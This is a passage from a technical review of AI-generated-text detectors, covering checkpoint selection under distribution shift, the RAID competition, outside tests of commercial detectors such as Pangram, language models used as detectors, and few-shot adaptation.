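They also prove, for a linear model, that adding a feature with an unstable relationship to the label can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on new data. The same could happen with a detector. Suppose a reliable cue in the wording gives the right answer for 90% of texts everywhere, while the number of paragraphs gives it for 95% of the training texts and 50% of new ones. Validating on a held-out split of the training data would select a checkpoint that relies on paragraph count over one that relies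 on wording, though it would be 40 points worse on new text. Validating on a mixed set in which paragraph count carried no information would select the checkpoint that relies on wording.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to cause an inverse relationship. Developers who collect recent web pages as "human" texts risk mislabelling some of them, because some of those pages are machine-written.

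It is unclear how often this happens, and Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate. The loss in performance can also be small. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes six searches for training settings. In five of them, the setting that scored best on familiar data was beaten on at least one outside test set, though some disagreement is likely by chance when there are several outside sets. On images of polyps and skin, the losses were at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the study's margin of noise. The chosen setting had the best average of the four across the three outside polyp sets.

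Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained the same 48 network configurations for each of several biological prediction tasks. They then correlated the models' ranking on validation data with their ranking on new data, a measure close to the $\rho$ in the formula. The correlations were between 0.44 and 0.77 for properties of molecules, but 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks. On the second protein task, the best model for new data was typically four times as wide as the one selected on validation data, and used twice the learning rate. More validation data from the same source would not have corrected this, because a different kind of model worked best under the new conditions.

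Measures computed from the trained network alone, such as how sharply the loss changes when the weights change, were meant to replace validation, but they were no more reliable where validation failed. One measure seemed to do very well on a protein task, but it had mostly chosen networks in which 99.8% of the units were inactive and the output was almost constant. A developer who wants a better guide than the held-out split will probably need labelled texts from elsewhere.

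### Which outside data choose well?

Validation data needs to do more than differ from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing training settings on seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the remaining one. The table gives the average test accuracy of ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, under each selection method. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, an artificial collection in which a digit's colour predicts its label differently in each domain.

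| Settings chosen on | All seven collections | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Choosing models on left-out domains did worse than choosing them on familiar ones, although most of the gap came from Colored MNIST. This is evidence that unfamiliar validation data don't always help, but it doesn't apply directly to MIX2k. Leaving out a domain means scoring models trained on less data than the final model, and the best settings for those models may not be the best for the final one. With MIX2k, developers score the same checkpoints they might keep.

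The choice of validation data can also determine whether a training method looks useful. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy was 51.8% when its settings were chosen on images from the training domains, no better than ordinary training. When settings were chosen on the test domain, its accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. Some of the IRM models trained during the search relied less on colour, but they were not selected when validation used images from the training domains.

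Choosing on the test domain uses labels that a developer wouldn't have, so it isn't a fair method, but it indicates how much could be gained from better selection. For ordinary training, the improvement was about two points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also discuss an earlier proposal to choose settings on a separate dataset, the closest of their cases to MIX2k. They note that its success depends on how closely the datasets are related.

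Their study changed how researchers compare methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with showing that many earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. The 2025 detector experiment calls for the same caution, because it may have used different selection rules for the new procedure and the baseline.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Here too, choosing a model on familiar data usually worked better: selection on held-out examples of familiar combinations usually beat selection on a combination left out of training, though it still fell 9.26% short of the best possible choice on average. The outside validation data contained only one combination, so they may have represented the other new ones poorly. A mixture of 18 datasets is broader,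 but a developer who needs a detector for student essays could have the same problem if few of the texts resemble essays.

Another approach keeps the held-out split and gives more weight to the texts that resemble the target. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the standard version, which multiplies the loss on each validation text $x$ by

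$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of the text in the target and the source. With enough data, the weighted average approaches the true target error. This requires that a given text be equally likely to be machine-written in both places, and that the source include every kind of text found in the target. It can correct for having too few essays, but not for having none, which is where a mixed set is most useful.

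The choice of human texts deserves as much care as the number of generators. Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that detectors recognise new generators mainly by how predictable a text is to a language model, and that formal human prose is predictable too. One detector, when set to catch 90% of the texts from new generators, also flagged 69% of the formal human writing from other collections. IRM and similar training methods did not solve this. They caught fewer machine texts from new generators, shifted the false positives to other writers, or left them in place. A mixed set with 75 generators but little formal human writing could therefore favour the checkpoints most likely to flag such writing as machine text, and the average score would not show this.

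### How much of the best score is luck?

The checkpoint that scores best on a mixed set does so partly because it is more accurate and partly by luck. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 0.65, the standard error on the 2,000 texts in MIX2k is about 1.1 percentage points. If 50 checkpoints all had this true accuracy and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 2.4 points too high on average, and at least 3.3 points too high in one case out of twenty. Macko and colleagues may have had more candidates. They trained their smaller models for up to ten epochs in batches of 32 and computed a validation score every 2,000 steps, which allows about 170 checkpoints. With that many independent checkpoints, the average excess would be about 2.9 points.

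Checkpoints from one run are far from independent, because they make many of the same mistakes. If a validation set happens to contain unusually hard texts, all the scores fall together and the choice is unaffected. Only the texts on which checkpoints disagree matter. If any two of them give different verdicts on a share $d$ of the $N$ texts, the average excess is roughly

$$c_n\sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

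For 50 checkpoints that disagree on 9% of the texts in MIX2k, this is about 1.1 points. Mdok's accuracy on MIX2k was 5.2 points higher than the earlier Qwen3-14B detector's, so luck in choosing its checkpoint probably explains only part of the difference.

The choice can be sound even if the winning score is inflated. If all the checkpoints are equally good, choosing a lucky one does no harm. If their true accuracies on the mixture have a standard deviation of 1 point, about the same as the noise from independent errors, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is real. If the standard deviation is 3 points, nearly nine-tenths of the lead is real.

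A validation set's peculiarities can cause more error than its small size. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) tested this with a network that brightens dark photographs. On a benchmark with 15 test images, choosing the checkpoint on the test images instead of separate validation images improved the reported quality by 0.08 to 0.16 decibels. The effect was larger on a benchmark with 100 test images, although sampling error alone would predict a smaller one. The reference pictures in that test set were darker than those in training, so an early checkpoint that still left photographs too dark got an inflated score.

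A detector's early checkpoints could benefit in the same way if their mistakes happened to suit the mixture. Adding more texts from the same 18 datasets would only favour those checkpoints more consistently, so the final test in step 6 needs different sources as well as different texts.

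## Can a detector score near-perfectly and also hold up on new text?

A detector can score near-perfectly and still work on new text, at least when that text is ordinary English prose that nobody has altered to evade detection. Most detectors that fail badly on new text come from researchers who trained them on one or a few public datasets. Companies that sell detectors train them on much more data, and their best products have made very few errors on texts that outsiders collected. Some general-purpose language models now do about as well without any detector training.

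### The RAID competition

Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, describe a competition on the RAID benchmark, which has 11 generators and eight kinds of writing, from recipes to poetry. Two of the nine teams caught more than 99% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 5% of human texts. Leidos, a technology contractor, caught 99.4% with its best detector, and Pangram, which sells AI detection, caught 99.3%. Both teams still caught 97.7% after the organisers disguised the machine texts in 11 ways, such as misspelling words or swapping in lookalike letters.

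The result shows that one detector can cover many known sources at once. Training on those sources did not guarantee this, since another team's fine-tuned RoBERTa caught only 81.3%. But the entrants had training texts from every generator and every kind of writing in the test, so only the individual documents were new. Dugan and colleagues say that the scores do not imply success on unseen generators. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *RAID* and found that unseen generators easily fooled the 12 detectors they tested.

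One team entered the competition with a detector that wasn't trained on RAID, and it caught about 57% of the machine texts. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain that low score, because Binoculars wasn't trained on RAID either and caught 79%.

The scoring was also lenient. An FPR of 5% would mean 50 false accusations among 1,000 honest students, and the organisers used the human texts in the test to set a separate threshold for each kind of writing. Detectors may also have relied on shortcuts. Dugan and colleagues noticed that only the machine-written recipes had numbered steps. After they removed the most obvious differences like this, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They say they can't yet tell whether such differences explain the near-perfect scores, and other shortcuts may remain in the data.

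### Commercial detectors on texts from elsewhere

Better evidence comes from researchers who tested finished detectors on texts of their own. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with an open-source one based on RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of reviews. They matched human passages with machine ones from four then-recent models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

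On medium and long passages, Pangram's FPR and miss rate (the share of machine texts it failed to catch) were both essentially zero, whether Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best on the passages or fixed it beforehand. Pangram was also the only detector that could keep its FPR to 0.5% without missing many more machine texts. GPTZero and Originality.ai did less well, especially on passages under 50 words. The RoBERTa detector often performed close to random guessing, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the study was done.

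Epoch AI, a research institute, ran a similar test in 2026 on the three commercial detectors. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

How low an FPR does a perfect record on 495 texts establish? If the true rate is $p$ and the texts are independent, the chance of no errors is $(1-p)^{495}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

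$$p=1-0.05^{1/495}\approx 0.60\%$$

A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider and ends at 0.74%. At a rate of 0.6%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 60. Since both upper bounds are above 0.5%, the test can't confirm that Pangram meets even the 0.5% limit. That would take 598 texts without an error. The passages also aren't fully independent. In the extreme case, where a detector flags all of an author's passages or none, the test amounts to 99 observations and the one-sided bound rises to 3%.

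Three other studies add to this evidence:

- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015.
- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran it on human texts from public detection datasets.
- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used it on web pages from a control period, before machine text was common.

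| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | Flagged | One-sided 95% upper bound on FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

An open model flagged 1,593 of the web pages, so they weren't easy for every detector. Together, these results make it unlikely that Pangram's high scores come from overfitting to one dataset.

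These tests share a weakness, however, which is that Pangram may have trained on some of their passages. Researchers can be sure that a text is human mainly when it predates modern chatbots, and companies also train on old public texts. For example, *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, but Pangram had already used RAID's training texts for the competition.

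A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as accusations. Pangram and GPTZero can return "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for both detectors when only "AI" verdicts count, but a much higher rate for Pangram when "mixed" verdicts count too.

### Pangram's own figures

The company reports even lower error rates. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the false positive rate comes from a million English web texts, which implies 41 false positives, and the miss rate comes from 519,993 texts by 26 generators.

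The three figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts. If some threshold gives a TPR of $t$ and an FPR of $f$, the AUROC must be at least $t(1-f)$, because raising the FPR above $f$ can never lower the TPR. Here that minimum is 0.9966, but the reported AUROC is 0.9916. The AUROC presumably comes from a harder set of texts or from a different score.

The company's miss rates also show how much a held-out figure depends on the texts. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a held-out miss rate of 0.14% for version 3.3. The eesel AI review gives 1.99% for Pangram 3 and 3.3 on the test set used for version 4. If both numbers describe the same detector, its miss rate was about 14 times as high on the second set.

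### Language models without detector training

Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as detectors, giving them one document at a time and asking who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The models had no web access, example texts or training for the task. The comparison covered 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, fiction, news and peer reviews.

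Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-generated texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts and Gemini flagged one. Gemini had no detector training set, so it can't have overfitted to one in the usual way. This makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that a detector with near-perfect scores must have learned the quirks of one dataset.

Gemini may have seen the test texts during training, since the datasets were public. To check this, Desai and colleagues collected 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tested 1,000 new news articles, 812 of which Pangram classified as human. Gemini flagged 0.5% of those 812 as machine-written, but this mainly measures agreement between two detectors, because nobody had verified who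 wrote the articles.

Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it made this argument about texts that a model had written from human ideas, it was right only 35% of the time. Desai and colleagues tested whether dates decided its verdicts by changing every year in 190 documents to 2026. At most four verdicts changed on either question, no more than when they reran the same prompt, so dates rarely decided the verdict.

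Language models have only recently become good at detecting machine text without being trained for it, and not all of them are. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a current open-weight model, misclassified 14% of the texts whose prose and ideas were both human.

The false positive rates deserve some caution. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English texts and some web pages that they doubted humans had written. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the texts most likely to cause errors. Two of the paper's authors also helped write Pangram's technical report, though the paper's main result is unlikely to benefit the company, since it shows that cheaper general-purpose models can match Pangram.

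### Where strong detectors still fail

*Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) is less encouraging. It compared 15 detection models from six systems, plus seven that Stowe and Patil trained, on seven English test sets and three collections of creative human writing. No system did well on everything, and the ranking changed greatly with the dataset and the metric. Overall, the models performed poorly on new human texts in high-risk areas.

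This doesn't directly contradict the good results for Pangram. Even when the overall result is poor, a few detectors can do much better than the rest, as they did in the study by Jabarian and Imas. But it means that a favourable test of one product is weak evidence about detectors in general.

The same product can also do well on one kind of machine text and badly on another. Epoch AI showed three language models five passages by a real author and asked for something new in the same style. It then had each model write on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. Pangram caught all 297 plainly prompted texts but missed 10% of the imitations, while GPTZero missed 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xia and colleagues' small research detectors also did worse when the prompt contained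 examples of human writing, so broad commercial training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Language also affects accuracy. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the non-English machine texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Pangram reported that version 3.3 wrongly flagged slightly more human text that had passed through Google Translate.

The study by Karr and colleagues is the most critical of commercial detectors. It tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology.

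Karr and colleagues point out that these are not confirmed errors, because some of the recent authors may have used AI. A comparison with older abstracts suggests that many did. In political science and theology together, Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts but 40 of the 158 recent ones. If it had mistaken the style of those fields for machine writing, it should have flagged some of the older abstracts too, unless it had trained on them.

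They also found higher scores for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. But they calculated this from human originals and machine rewrites together, so it may only reflect how the model rewrites abstracts.

Their experiments with altered text are more informative. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract, and Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions from the earlier period and 80% of those from the later one. Whether these flags are wrong depends on the definition of machine text. Karr and colleagues treat them as a risk to honest authors who use AI for editing, while Desai and colleagues would count them as correct, so no detector can satisfy both definitions.

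When Karr and colleagues then ran all the machine rewrites through Undetectable AI, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different tool, StealthGPT, so success against one evasion tool doesn't guarantee success against another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the resulting abstracts still made sense, so some may have been unusable.

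Professional editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional English editing. Scores fell after editing for some of the 13 detectors and rose for others, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for seven. Both versions of each document have the same author and subject, so differences between writers can't explain the change.

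### Broader training and harder examples

Some detectors hold up much better than others, probably in part because they were trained on a broader range of data. For the RAID competition, Pangram started from a detector it had already trained on many datasets, languages, generators and kinds of prompt.

Moderately broad training data is not enough, though. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three pooled benchmarks and tested them on a fourth. Their best pooled detector had a higher AUROC than any detector trained on a single outside benchmark when tested on MIRAGE (0.868 against 0.828) and peer reviews (0.997 against 0.995), but pooling helped little or not at all on MAGE and FAID. Three benchmarks may be too few to cover the variety of human writing.

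Another likely reason is training on the human texts that a detector gets wrong. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call this hard negative mining. Pangram trains a detector, runs it on a large collection of human texts and picks out the ones it wrongly flags as machine-written. A language model then writes a "mirror" of each, a machine text on the same subject and in a similar form. Pangram adds both versions to the training data and retrains the detector.

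The mirrors make shortcuts less useful. Suppose a detector flags human product reviews as machine-written because they have only one paragraph. Adding only those reviews to the training data might teach it that single-paragraph reviews are always human. If each one is paired with a single-paragraph machine review, paragraph count no longer separates the classes, and the detector has to use something else.

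This method needs a lot of human text. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% wrongly flags about 1,000 out of a million human texts, which is enough to learn from. It would wrongly flag only about nine of the 9,101 human training texts in the PAN 2025 competition.

It is unclear how much hard examples contribute. Three of the top four teams in the RAID competition focused on them in some way, but the winner, Leidos, did not. The outside evaluations compare finished products that differ in many ways, so they can't separate the effect of hard examples from that of more data or a larger model.

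For general-purpose models, overall ability seems to matter most. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found that detection accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a combined index of general capabilities. More capable models also tend to be newer, and may have been trained on more machine text and more discussion of how to recognise it.

### Adapting a detector with a few target texts

A developer without a company's resources can instead adapt a detector to the texts it will be used on. Shen and colleagues tried this on MAGE, training on nine subject areas and adapting to the tenth with ten human and ten machine texts. They froze RoBERTa and trained only a small set of added weights, about 0.7% of the total. The aim was to find starting values for these weights from which a detector could adapt quickly:

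1. Draw ten human and ten machine texts from one of the nine familiar areas.
2. Take three small training steps on these 20 texts.
3. Measure the adjusted detector's loss on other texts from the same area.
4. Change the starting values in the direction that lowers this loss.

They repeated the procedure 2,000 times, using several areas each time. They adapted to the new area by taking the same three steps on its 20 labelled texts. This method produced the rise in average TPR at 1% FPR from 0.588 to 0.625 mentioned earlier.

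They then combined the original detector's score $p_o$ with the adapted detector's score $p_a$:

$$\hat p=w\,p_o+(1-w)\,p_a,\qquad w=2\,|p_o-0.5|$$

The combined score follows the original detector when it is confident and the adapted one when it isn't. It raised the average TPR to 0.690 and beat the original detector in nine of the ten areas. Some of this gain may be luck, because Shen and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scores and reported the best. Mixing the two scores in fixed proportions reached an average of only 0.636.

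The combination ranks texts better but still falsely flags many human texts at the usual threshold of 0.5. The original detector gave 60.4% of human texts from new areas a score of at least 0.95. For these texts, $w$ is at least 0.9, so the combined score is at least $0.9\times0.95=0.855$, even if the adapted detector gives them a score of zero. The combined detector would therefore still flag all of them.

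A user would therefore need a new threshold, and ten human texts are far too few to find one that flags only 1% of human writing. The reported TPR of 0.690 depends on a threshold chosen using up to 500 human test texts from each new area.

The machine texts may be harder to obtain. A university can use essays from before 2022 as human examples, but it has to guess which models and prompts its students use. The target texts may contribute little, since Shen and colleagues got almost the same results with anywhere from 5 to 50 per class when they adapted a MAGE detector to HC3. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from the starting values. But they always used at least five per class, so their results don't show whether the method would work without labelled target texts.
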